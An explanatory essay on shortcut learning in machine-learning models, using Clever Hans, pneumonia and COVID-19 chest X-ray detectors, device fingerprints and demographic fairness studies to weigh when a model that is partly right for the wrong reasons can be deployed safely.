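# When a model that is partly right for the wrong reasons can still be deployed safely

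## What it means for a model to be right for the wrong reasons

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans appeared to count, read and do sums by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported in *Clever Hans* that the horse got 89% of answers right when it could see the questioner and 6% when large blinders blocked its view. Hans had learned to stop tapping when questioners jerked their heads slightly upward, which they did without noticing once the count reached the right number.

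Machine-learning models can be right in the same way. A model learns a rule from examples (its training data), and the examples rarely determine which rule it learns. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than random guessing when the layout changed. It had learned to use the shapes' positions and ignore their appearance. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller, and no test on pictures with the old layout could have distinguished these rules.

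In this example, shape is the core feature, the part of the input that bears on the answer in the intended way. Location is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data through a link that may not hold elsewhere. A model's deployment distribution is the mix of cases it is used on, along with the links between cues and answers in those cases. A distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the deployment distribution. One contributor to *Causality in digital medicine* considers unknown distribution shifts among the most pressing challenges in medical imaging.

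Whether a model is right for the wrong reasons depends on which solution was intended, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is in the eye of the beholder. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives the example of a model that sorts landbirds from waterbirds. Such a model often relies on the background, which is a shortcut if the task is to classify the bird but the core feature if the task is to sort the pictures by habitat. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that the data collection created. Waterbirds do appear on water more often, but a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of how someone gathered them. The signature is the bigger worry for anyone deciding whether to use the model, because nothing outside the dataset maintains that correlation.

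Changing a cue while keeping the right answer the same can show that a model relies on a shortcut, whereas finding that the cue is present is not enough. Pfungst tested Hans this way. He told the horse to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave similar results. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) uses much the same method to document a shortcut in a model that predicts which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a given problem. The algorithms use only the ranking of candidate solutions, so stretching the scores unevenly without changing their order doesn't affect which algorithm wins. But the stretching reduced the model's R² (roughly, the share of the variation in results that it accounts for) from 0.85 to 0.23, while a model that used only features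 immune to the stretching stayed at 0.45.

### Non-causal is not the same as unstable

A model can rely on a feature that does not cause the outcome and still be right for the right reasons. In pneumonia, part of the lung fills with fluid, which shows on an X-ray as a white patch, or opacity. Radiologists look for this opacity, although it does not cause the pneumonia. Defining a shortcut as any non-causal feature would wrongly include the opacity.

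Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call a prediction anticausal when the model infers a cause from its effect. To find which way causation runs, they ask whether editing the image before anyone labels it would change the label. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change the biopsy result, because the disease causes the image, but it would change a doctor's visual verdict of "suspicious", because that label is caused by the image. A white patch on a lung is therefore an equally good sign of pneumonia wherever the labels came from, but it could count as an effect of the label if they came from a laboratory and as a cause if they came from a person reading films.

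Anyone deploying a model needs to know whether the link between a feature and the answer holds. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) calls a feature stable if the probability of each answer, given the feature, is the same in every environment (every hospital, say), and unstable if that probability varies. Few medical signs would strictly meet this definition of stability. An opacity, for example, is weaker evidence of pneumonia on a ward full of heart-failure patients, whose lungs also fill with fluid. In practice, then, stability is a matter of degree and depends on which environments are compared.

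In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) trained models in one setting and tested them in another on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. On every task, models that used all the features were more accurate in both settings than models that used only the causal ones. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy in the new setting.

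In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of the datasets with the widest gaps. Many of the features listed as causal were among those whose link to the outcome changed most between settings, including age in the data on public health coverage. The links for many non-causal features hardly changed. Either the list was wrong or some unmeasured cause was at work, so the results don't refute causal theory. They do weaken the practical advice to discard every non-causal feature.

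Machlanski and colleagues also simulated data in which one causal feature and several non-causal ones predict a number. They trained one model on the causal feature alone and another on all the features, then reversed the sign of the non-causal links in the test data. The model with all the features did better when the links were intact, but the causal model did better when they were reversed. A small shift may not be enough to put the causal model ahead. Salaudeen et al. (2024) state in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a benchmark can show the advantage of avoiding shortcuts only if the shortcut correlation reverses in the new setting, or at least becomes much noisier.

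*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) describes a system for predicting outcomes in intensive care. Under the paper's assumptions about how settings differ, the version with only causal inputs is provably the best in the worst case, but the version with all inputs did even better in the tests. The theorem doesn't establish how likely the worst case is at a particular hospital, which depends on the hospital itself.

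### What researchers mean by "spurious"

Most papers on the subject discuss spurious correlations, but they do not all mean the same thing by the term. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it comes from coincidence or a common cause, with no causal link between the two things themselves. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the nights. Tides and night light are therefore correlated, though changing the tide would not change the light. This correlation is spurious but about as dependable as the moon's cycle, so a model that predicted changes in the tide from the brightness of the night might do fairly well.

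Bell and Wang surveyed 287 machine-learning papers to see why researchers object to a correlation. Only 12 relied on a causal definition. Researchers usually objected to what the correlation does in practice, and Bell and Wang sort these objections into four "frames". They apply the frames to a pneumonia detector that Zech and colleagues studied in 2018, using chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The detector had learned to recognise a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, in a slightly different position at each hospital. It could therefore identify the hospital and make a fair guess at the diagnosis from how common pneumonia is there. This shortcut is documented, and the detector did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

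| Frame | What is wrong with relying on the token | Papers, out of 287 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generalizability | The link may fail for other patients and hospitals | 126 |
| Relevance | The token has no bearing on the state of the lung | 104 |
| Harmfulness | A wrong diagnosis could hurt a patient | 80 |
| Human-likeness | A physician would not diagnose from it | 53 |

(Some papers fall under more than one frame.)

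All four objections apply to the token, but one can apply without the others. Mentions of minority groups are common in abusive text because those groups attract so much abuse. This correlation is stable, but using it is harmful because a filter that relies on it will flag harmless sentences about those groups. Conversely, a diagnostic model might find a sign that no physician uses, and most hospitals would welcome it if it proved reliable.

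Bell and Wang's most useful point for deployment decisions concerns generalisability, the most common frame for spuriousness. Researchers ask that correlations generalise but rarely specify to which conditions. No correlation holds under every possible distribution, so requiring correlations to generalise everywhere would make all of them spurious. The requirement makes sense only for a set of conditions that someone has named.

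### What a shortcut costs in accuracy

The trade-off is easier to see with numbers. Let the agreement rate, q, be the share of cases in which the shortcut points to the true answer. Let a1 be the model's accuracy on those cases and a0 its accuracy on the rest. Then

accuracy = q·a1 + (1 − q)·a0

Suppose a model uses a shortcut that gives the right answer in a fraction q of cases. With invented figures, say the model is right 98% of the time when the shortcut is right (a1 = 0.98) and 60% of the time when the shortcut is wrong (a0 = 0.60). Its overall accuracy is then 0.60 + 0.38q, which is 96.1% at q = 0.95 and 79% at q = 0.5, where the shortcut is no better than a coin toss. A second model that doesn't use the shortcut and is right 90% of the time at any q would match the first when q is about 0.79. The model with the shortcut makes fewer mistakes only when q is higher than that.

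But the average hides the fact that, even at q = 0.95, the model with the shortcut is only 60% accurate for one patient in twenty. Out of a thousand patients, it makes 39 errors, with 19 among the 950 for whom the shortcut agrees with the truth and 20 among the 50 for whom it does not. The shortcut-free model makes 100 errors, but only 5 are in the group of 50. Switching to it would add 76 errors in the large group and prevent 15 in the small one. So if an error in the small group does more than about five times as much harm, the shortcut-free model is the better choice even at q = 0.95. The harm could plausibly differ that much in the token example, because the small group would include patients who have pneumonia at a hospital where it is rare, and the likely error is to send them home.

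Ordinary training does little to prevent this pattern. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that training minimises the average error, so the model will favour a shortcut that is easier to learn than the core feature. The paper contrasts the average error with the error in the worst-off subgroup. A subgroup is a set of cases reported separately because the average can hide its error rate. Medical studies often report the AUC instead of accuracy. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It can hide poor performance in a subgroup just as easily as average accuracy can.

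The same calculation roughly applies to the algorithm-selection model that Tanaka and colleagues tested. Stretching the scores leaves the true results unchanged, so R² on a mixture of ordinary and stretched problems should fall from 0.85 to 0.23 in proportion to the share of stretched problems. The model with the shortcut would then predict better than the 0.45 model as long as more than about 35% of the problems were ordinary. Tanaka and colleagues do not make this calculation. They conclude that models should rely only on information that the algorithms use, but following that advice would give less accurate predictions to a user who expected few stretched problems.

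The formula holds a1 and a0 fixed as q changes, but a new scanner or a sicker group of patients could lower both. Measuring q is also hard because it requires true diagnoses, which in a working hospital may arrive weeks later or never.

### Two positions on known reliance

One position is that a known shortcut disqualifies a model. Geirhos and colleagues write that "shortcut learning is to be avoided", and Tanaka and colleagues that "to trust a model, we must suppress shortcut learning". *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) supports this with an engineering argument. It distinguishes risk, where the odds of harm are known, from uncertainty, where they are not, and holds that safety requires reducing both. An agreement rate of 0.95 on last year's data describes risk only if the deployment distribution stays the same. One way to handle a hazard is to exclude it,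 as airship builders can do with hydrogen. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest that in machine learning this means using models that people can interpret and excluding features with no causal relation to the outcome. Features caused by the outcome must count as causally related, since otherwise an X-ray model would also have to exclude lung opacity. They accept that accuracy on standard tests may fall. COVID-19 X-ray models that recognised the source of the image strongly support this position.

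The other position is that a model may rely on such a link under stated conditions. Banning this lowers accuracy wherever the link does hold, by 61 extra errors per thousand patients in the invented example. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* argues that one need not discard unstable features if one can "use them in the right way", and it tests the idea on coloured images of handwritten digits. The digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time in every setting. Colour's reliability varies between settings, so a rule based on colour alone would beat shape only where colour agrees with the label more than 75% of the time. But if colour were known to agree only 10% of the time, reversing the rule would give the right label in 90% of cases. The paper's method estimates how colour relates to the label in a new setting by using the predictions from shape as provisional labels. The paper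 supports the method with a proof, whose main condition is that shape and colour carry no overlapping information once the label and the setting are known. The general position also depends on whether anyone can check its conditions while the model is in use.

The model also has to be useful under the conditions where it is reliable. Hans the horse was very reliable only when he could see someone who knew the answer, but a questioner who already knows the answer doesn't need to ask Hans. When Pfungst tested whether he could read numbers from cards, Hans scored 98% if the questioner knew the number and 8% if nobody present did.

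### Four safeguards

Restricting the domain means using the model only where someone has shown that the link holds, for example in certain hospitals, on certain scanners or for certain kinds of patient. For automated driving systems, the declared conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, are called the operational design domain. The restriction is meant to keep q in the formula high.

Detecting shift means checking for signs that the deployment distribution has moved away from the training data. A shift detector is one kind of runtime monitor, which is any component that checks during use whether to trust the model's output. A monitor that checks only the images can miss a fall in q that doesn't change how the images look.

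In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, and its coverage is the share of cases it answers. Varshney and Alemzadeh, who call this the "reject option", warn that the usual measure of confidence means little where the training data had few examples. They would send rare combinations of features straight to a person. Shortcuts add another difficulty because they can make a model confident in cases it gets wrong.

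When the model abstains or a monitor flags a problem, a fallback has to take over. It may be a person, a test or a safe manoeuvre, but the time available limits the options. A radiologist can take a second look at a doubtful scan the same afternoon. For decisions made in milliseconds, Varshney and Alemzadeh think only something like a dead man's switch, which stops a train if the driver lets go, will work.

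## COVID-19 X-ray models that recognised the source of the image

The pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals by a metal token comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), a study of how well such detectors work in new hospitals. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Pneumonia probably was more common at Mount Sinai, because most of its images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labels may also have widened the gap, since a Mount Sinai image counted as positive if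 the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

Zech and colleagues trained one model on the Mount Sinai and NIH images together. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana images. But its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. A model can do better on two hospitals together than on either one because AUC measures how often it ranks a patient with pneumonia above a patient without it, and the combined test set includes pairs from different hospitals. Going by the hospitals' overall pneumonia rates, about 73% of the pairs in that set match a pneumonia patient from Mount Sinai with a pneumonia-free patient from NIH. Knowing which hospital each patient came from is enough to rank such a pair correctly. When Zech and colleagues ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, the AUC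 was 0.861.

They trained another network to identify the hospital from the image. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that most affect the output, highlighted the token. But covering the token would probably not have helped, because an average of 36 of the 49 regions in each NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

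A network that can identify the hospital might not use that information to predict pneumonia. Zech and colleagues tested this by building five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
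| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal across the training hospitals, the model did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. The more their rates differed, the better it did at those hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because that dataset had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the model was using the hospital as a shortcut to predict pneumonia.

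### The same test on COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, researchers had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients. Many took positive images from any source they could find and negative images from older archives. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the kind of detector these researchers had published and examined what it had learned. Their first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, most of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The second dataset, which was meant to be cleaner, had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images, all from the Valencia region of Spain, although the negative images came from a single hospital and an earlier period.

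Models trained on the first dataset did very well on new images from the same dataset but lost half their predictive performance on the Valencian images. DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Valencian dataset to contain fewer shortcuts, but models trained on it also did well on new Valencian images and badly on the first dataset.

They also checked whether the gap had an innocent explanation. It persisted with simpler networks, and when an image counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. The second result rules out the possibility that the Valencian patients had less visible disease.

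DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cues using saliency maps, which mark the pixels with the most influence on the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that show left and right, arrows left over from publication, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. Next, the researchers trained generative networks to make COVID-negative images look positive and the reverse. These networks altered the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they often added or removed text markers and changed the image borders too.

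The last method was to edit the images by hand and see how the model's output changed. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image lowered the model's log odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the positive image and raised them by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplied the negative image's odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

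So the shortcut is well documented for both the pneumonia and the COVID-19 detectors. Neither study tested a safeguard.

### Why the usual test missed it

DeGrave and colleagues use the term "worst-case confounding" for when every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another. Any difference between the sources, such as the scanner, the file format or the patients' age, then also predicts the label. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) mentions an even simpler cue, which is whether the image dates from before 2020.

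Harkness, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions*, found several such differences in COVIDx, a popular public collection of images from many sources. The COVID-19 images from one source consistently had disc-shaped markers. Almost all the children were in the non-COVID group, so a model could do well by recognising children. The original images ranged from 299 to 1,024 pixels across, and resizing can leave traces.

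Developers normally check a model on images held back from training. This guards against memorising individual images, but the held-back images come from the same sources as the rest. In the earlier formula, the agreement rate q is 1 in both the training data and the test data. The test therefore measures only a1, the accuracy when the shortcut is right, and not a0, the accuracy when it is wrong. Testing on more held-back images would only make the estimate of a1 more precise.

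In *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022) tested networks on images with the sources swapped. They trained four standard networks on positive images from COVIDx and negative images from Valencia. On new images with the same arrangement, the networks found 84% to 94% of the infected patients. When the positive images came from Valencia and the negative ones from COVIDx, they found only 4% to 8%. Networks trained with the opposite arrangement found 42% to 80% when their sources were swapped, but more than half of their positive results were false.

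Janizek told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that the usual training techniques for weakening associations between source and disease don't work when the association is perfect. One common technique penalises a network for keeping information about the source. If source and disease always go together in the training data, that penalty also discourages the network from learning to recognise the disease.

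Removing the obvious marks isn't enough. Dhont and colleagues blacked out everything outside the lungs before training, which removed the text and symbols. The networks trained on COVIDx still did about as well as before on COVIDx images and much worse on Valencian ones. They concluded that the networks were using overall differences in the pixels, such as contrast and noise. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* supports this explanation. In that study, networks built to detect particular shortcuts detected differences in contrast and sharpness between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had put together.

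### Why limiting the model to one hospital does not rescue it

Most of the COVID-19 detectors had no original hospital to which they could be restricted if they failed in new ones. DeGrave seemed to leave room for such a restriction when he told the Allen School that a model with a shortcut "will often only work in the hospital in which it was developed". But most of these detectors were trained on images of infected people from journal figures and uninfected people from an older archive, and no hospital's patients are divided that way. In a real hospital, infected and uninfected patients pass through the same scanners, so the source cue is the same for everyone and cannot help to tell them apart.

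A high agreement rate q between the shortcut and the true answer is not enough to make a restricted domain safe. The cue must also differ between sick and healthy patients within that domain. Suppose that 5% of a hospital's patients have COVID-19 and that its images resemble the negative source. The shortcut then predicts "negative" for every patient, which is correct for 95% of them. A model that used only this shortcut would be 95% accurate but would miss every infected patient, and its AUC would be 0.5.

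A real model may also have learned something about the lungs, which it can still use when all the images come from one source. The pneumonia detector kept much of its performance in that case. Zech and colleagues' combined model had an AUC of 0.805 within Mount Sinai, compared with 0.802 for a model trained only on Mount Sinai images. Within NIH, the corresponding figures were 0.733 and 0.750. The shortcut seems to have done little harm within either hospital, but it didn't help there either, and a buyer who expected the advertised 0.931 would have been badly misled.

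Harkness and colleagues trained three published model designs on the COVIDx dataset to sort X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and no pneumonia. The models' accuracy was 86% to 88% on COVIDx, but 22% to 45% on 1,369 X-rays from Leeds Teaching Hospitals, an English hospital trust. Because 611 of the Leeds images showed COVID-19 patients, answering "COVID-19" every time would also have been about 45% accurate.

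The source shortcut may not explain the whole fall. COVIDx also has serious labelling problems. Of 4,305 "pneumonia" images from one contributing dataset, only 264 originally had that label. The networks may therefore have learned to separate COVID-19 from a mixture of other lung conditions, which is a different task from the one in Leeds. Still, the Leeds result is the most direct evidence here about use within a single institution, and it gives no reason to think that restricting the domain would have worked.

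A model can sometimes recognise the source of an image even within one hospital. Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish portable scans from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and its emergency department with 100% accuracy. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with inverted colours. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8%. On those figures, a rule based only on the department would have an AUC of about 0.51, so it would have been a weak shortcut. The difference in prevalence could be larger between intensive care and an outpatient clinic, for example. But the doctor already knows where the patient is, so a model that infers the department from the image and adjusts its answer to match offers little help.

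Better data collection is more promising. According to a Physics World article about the COVID-19 study, DeGrave and Janizek advise every institution in such research to contribute both positive and negative images. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) describes a model trained on images from 3,264 positive and 4,802 negative patients at a single site. Its AUC was 0.82 on later patients at that site, 0.81 and 0.82 at two others, and 0.79 on a dataset from many institutions. These scores are well below the AUCs above 0.93 that Harkness and colleagues measured on COVIDx, but they changed little between hospitals.

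### Fingerprints from identical machines

Collecting both kinds of image at every site may not be enough if a site has several machines. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) compared four machines of the same model that perform a newer type of scan, in which laser pulses make tissue give off ultrasound. They found that each machine left its own marks on the images, from causes such as sensor noise, variations in laser energy and broken or mistimed sensors.

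Two of the machines had scanned 295 people, some healthy and some with peripheral artery disease, which narrows the arteries of the legs. After Bender and colleagues corrected the images for the known faults, the visible differences largely disappeared, but a network could still identify the machine with an AUC of 1.0. With all the laser wavelengths, a network achieved an AUC of 0.98 even from a patch 3 millimetres square, about 1% of the image.

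The researchers then trained networks to detect the disease, varying how strongly the disease was correlated with the machine in the training data. The correlation, φ, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning none. At a φ of −0.5, the model did well on test data with an equal or stronger correlation in the same direction, and got steadily worse as the correlation weakened and reversed. It tended to classify people as ill if they had been scanned on the first machine and healthy if they had been scanned on the second. At the extremes of φ, the model's answers depended entirely on the machine.

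Bias was already evident when φ had a magnitude of 0.25. In a study with equal numbers of sick and healthy people and equal use of both machines, that would mean that 62.5% of the people on one machine were ill, compared with 37.5% on the other. An imbalance this large could easily arise by accident, especially in a small study. Models were also prone to rely on the machine because it was much easier to recognise than the disease, for which the AUC was only about 0.77.

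When the disease was equally common on both machines, the model's error rates did not differ significantly between them, even though its early layers still carried information about the machine. Zech and colleagues' experiment with equal pneumonia rates is consistent with this. Balancing the data seems to work better than trying to remove every trace of the source from the images, although excluding patients to balance it leaves less training data.

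The two machines in the disease experiment were different versions of the same model, so the results may exaggerate how much identical machines differ. But Bender and colleagues warn that even a single machine changes as its sensors age or its software is updated. If a hospital scans its healthy volunteers one year and its patients the next, an AI model could use the scan date as a shortcut, even on the same machine.

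### The case for disqualifying the model

DeGrave and colleagues call explainable AI (methods for identifying which features a model uses) "a prerequisite to clinical deployment". They want developers to verify that a model relies on the desired signals. This is close to the view of Geirhos and colleagues and Tanaka and colleagues that shortcuts must be avoided or suppressed, and the COVID-19 detectors are a strong argument for that view.

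Part of the argument is that the failure is hard to see. The detectors had excellent test scores, and a text marker could make one of them give a wrong answer with almost complete confidence. A rule that passes only low-confidence cases to a radiologist would miss such an error. Overall accuracy might also look good in a hospital where few patients are infected. To notice the missed cases, staff would have to compare the model's answers with laboratory tests, but they might not test a patient whose X-ray was read as negative.

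Finding one shortcut is a reason to expect others, because they all come from the same training data. Researchers examining COVID-19 datasets first found shortcuts based on markers, then others based on shoulders, borders, contrast and sharpness. A model that passes a test at another hospital may still be using shortcuts, because some of them work there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-ray beam had passed through the body, in images from new hospitals. They concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their models' performance.

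The errors also fall unequally, because a model that relies on a shortcut does worst on patients for whom the cue suggests the wrong diagnosis. These can be people of a particular age, sex or race. In Bender and colleagues' experiment, they were sick people scanned on one machine and healthy people scanned on the other. Patients cannot protect themselves from these errors, since they don't choose the scanner and don't know that it matters.

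Finally, doctors cannot allow for a shortcut if they don't know the model is using it. DeGrave describes a model that infers that a patient is old and raises the probability of COVID-19 because the disease is more common in older people. He says that the shortcut "is not wrong per se", but a doctor would expect the finding to be based on patterns of disease in the image. A doctor who had already taken the patient's age into account would then count it twice. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretable systems against critics who think that preferring them would sacrifice too much accuracy. They are concerned with opaque models in general, and it doesn't follow from their argument that every known shortcut disqualifies a model.

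The harm from these models has mostly been predicted rather than observed. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of the detectors was probably "rare or nonexistent", partly because hospitals had laboratory tests. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, published in 2025, cites a review conducted a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable models, and gives shortcut learning as a major reason.

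### The reply that reliability is enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that medicine often accepts treatments because there is evidence they work, even when the mechanism is unknown, and that demanding explanations from AI could mean giving up accuracy. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue for what they call computational reliabilism, the view that a doctor can be justified in believing an algorithm's result because the algorithm is reliable, even if nobody can follow how it got there.

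However, justified belief may not be enough to justify treatment. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues make this point in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021). They find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. In a 2025 review of the debate, Blackman opposes black boxes that act autonomously but doesn't oppose every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation.

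The comparison with aspirin fails for the COVID-19 detectors because they were not reliable. Aspirin relieved pain in the same sort of people who went on to take it, but the detectors got their best scores on a test in which the images of infected and uninfected patients always came from different sources. Patients at a hospital are not separated that way. On the Leeds images, the best of three designs did no better than giving every image the same answer. By then, researchers had also found much of the mechanism, which gave good reason to expect the detectors to fail elsewhere.

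The COVID-19 detectors are weak support for a general rule that any shortcut disqualifies a model. Requiring a model to be reliable where it is used would have been enough to reject them. That requirement could also allow a model whose shortcut had held up there, provided that the tests included patients for whom the shortcut might be wrong and that someone kept checking the model.

Zech and colleagues point out that a pneumonia model might learn to recognise portable scanners, which hospitals everywhere use for sicker patients. Such a model could pass reliability tests at many hospitals and still be of little clinical use. A hospital aware of the cue would know to test the model separately on portable and ordinary scans, and to test it again if the hospital changed which patients get which type of scan.

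The tools for finding the cues a model uses are imperfect, which is a problem for making explainability a condition of use. The saliency maps in Dhont and colleagues' study highlighted areas outside the lungs, yet blacking those areas out hardly changed the results. The study also included networks trained on positive and negative images from the single Valencian collection. Their saliency maps looked wrong too, but their results were fairly steady. They found 59% to 71% of infected patients in the Valencian test set and 57% to 72% in COVIDx. A rule that required sensible saliency maps would have rejected these networks for the wrong reason, since the better reason to reject them was that they missed more than a quarter of infected patients.

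## Whether removing the shortcut makes a model safer in a new hospital

A developer who finds a shortcut can try to train it out of the model and then offer the repaired model to new hospitals. The COVID-19 detectors were poor candidates for this, because the source of the image and the diagnosis always went together in their training data. Shortcuts based on age, sex or race are more promising candidates, because these traits are often correlated with disease, but not perfectly. The training data therefore include young patients with enlarged hearts and old patients without them.

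Unlike a metal token in the corner of an X-ray, these attributes may be medically relevant. Age, for example, affects the risk of many diseases, so a model may be right to make some use of it.

### Chest X-ray models that encode age, sex and race

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, 2024) used six collections of chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They trained 3,456 networks on one collection, from Boston, varying the task, the demographic attribute, the training method and the settings. Each network was trained to identify either fluid around the lungs (effusion), a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart or an X-ray with nothing abnormal.

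To measure how strongly a network encoded an attribute such as age, the researchers froze the network and trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's age group from its internal features. A higher AUC for this classifier meant the network carried more information about age. They measured fairness by the fairness gap, which is the difference in how often the network missed disease in two groups, such as patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. A miss meant clearing a patient who had the disease in question or, for the fourth task, which wasn't tied to one of the three diseases, calling an ill patient healthy.

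Ordinary training produced gaps in all four tasks, the largest about 30 percentage points between age groups. Their size also depends on the type of image. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reported a 43-point gap between age groups for a retinal disease, but gaps of under 2 points on skin images.

Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger fairness gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in the "nothing abnormal" task and 0.59 for sex in the collapsed-lung task. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models use demographic shortcuts, but they note that a network can encode an attribute without using it. Their evidence is less direct than that from the COVID-19 experiments, in which researchers swapped the side markers and saw the output change. Some training settings might increase both encoding and unfairness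 without one causing the other.

The researchers compared ordinary training with five alternatives. One rebalances the groups, and another concentrates on the group with the worst results. Two are adversarial, meaning that a second network is trained to predict the demographic attribute from the first network's features, while the first is trained to prevent this. The last averages the network's weights over the course of training and doesn't target demographics.

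The corrections worked on new images from Boston. Ordinary models missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest groups, and some corrected models closed this gap while keeping a similar AUC. Yang and colleagues call a model "locally optimal" if no other model with at least the same AUC has a smaller gap on the original data.

In the "nothing abnormal" task, fairer models had lower average precision, another summary of accuracy, and their calibration differed more between groups. A model is calibrated if, among the patients it gives a 30% chance of disease, about 30% have it. These differences matter for selective prediction because a single confidence threshold would let through more errors in one group than in another.

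### Why the fairness did not travel

Models' rankings by overall AUC in Boston largely held at the other sites, but their rankings by fairness often did not. Yang and colleagues looked at 16 combinations of task and attribute. In five of them, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. For effusion and age it was very strong, with a correlation of 0.98. A hospital would not know in advance which case applied to it.

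The reason becomes clearer when the gap is split into parts. For women and men, for example:

gap at the new site = gap at the old site + (rise in women's miss rate − rise in men's miss rate)

Correcting a model on the original data shrinks only the first term, the gap in that data. One model, trained on X-rays from Stanford to recognise when nothing was abnormal, wrongly called ill men and women healthy at almost the same rate there. On the Boston images, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. The developer could not have predicted this from the original data.

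The sites differ enough to make such uneven changes likely, because a correction tuned to one site's mix of patients may not suit another's. Patients over 80 account for 15% of the Boston images, 23% of those from Alicante in Spain and under 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). An enlarged heart appears in 15% of the Boston images and 2.5% of the NIH ones.

Yang and colleagues then asked how a developer with only the original data should choose a model for use elsewhere. They compared eight selection rules across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute, considering only models with a satisfactory AUC. On average, choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information gave smaller fairness gaps elsewhere than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. One of the adversarial methods, which remove demographic information, did best of the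 training methods.

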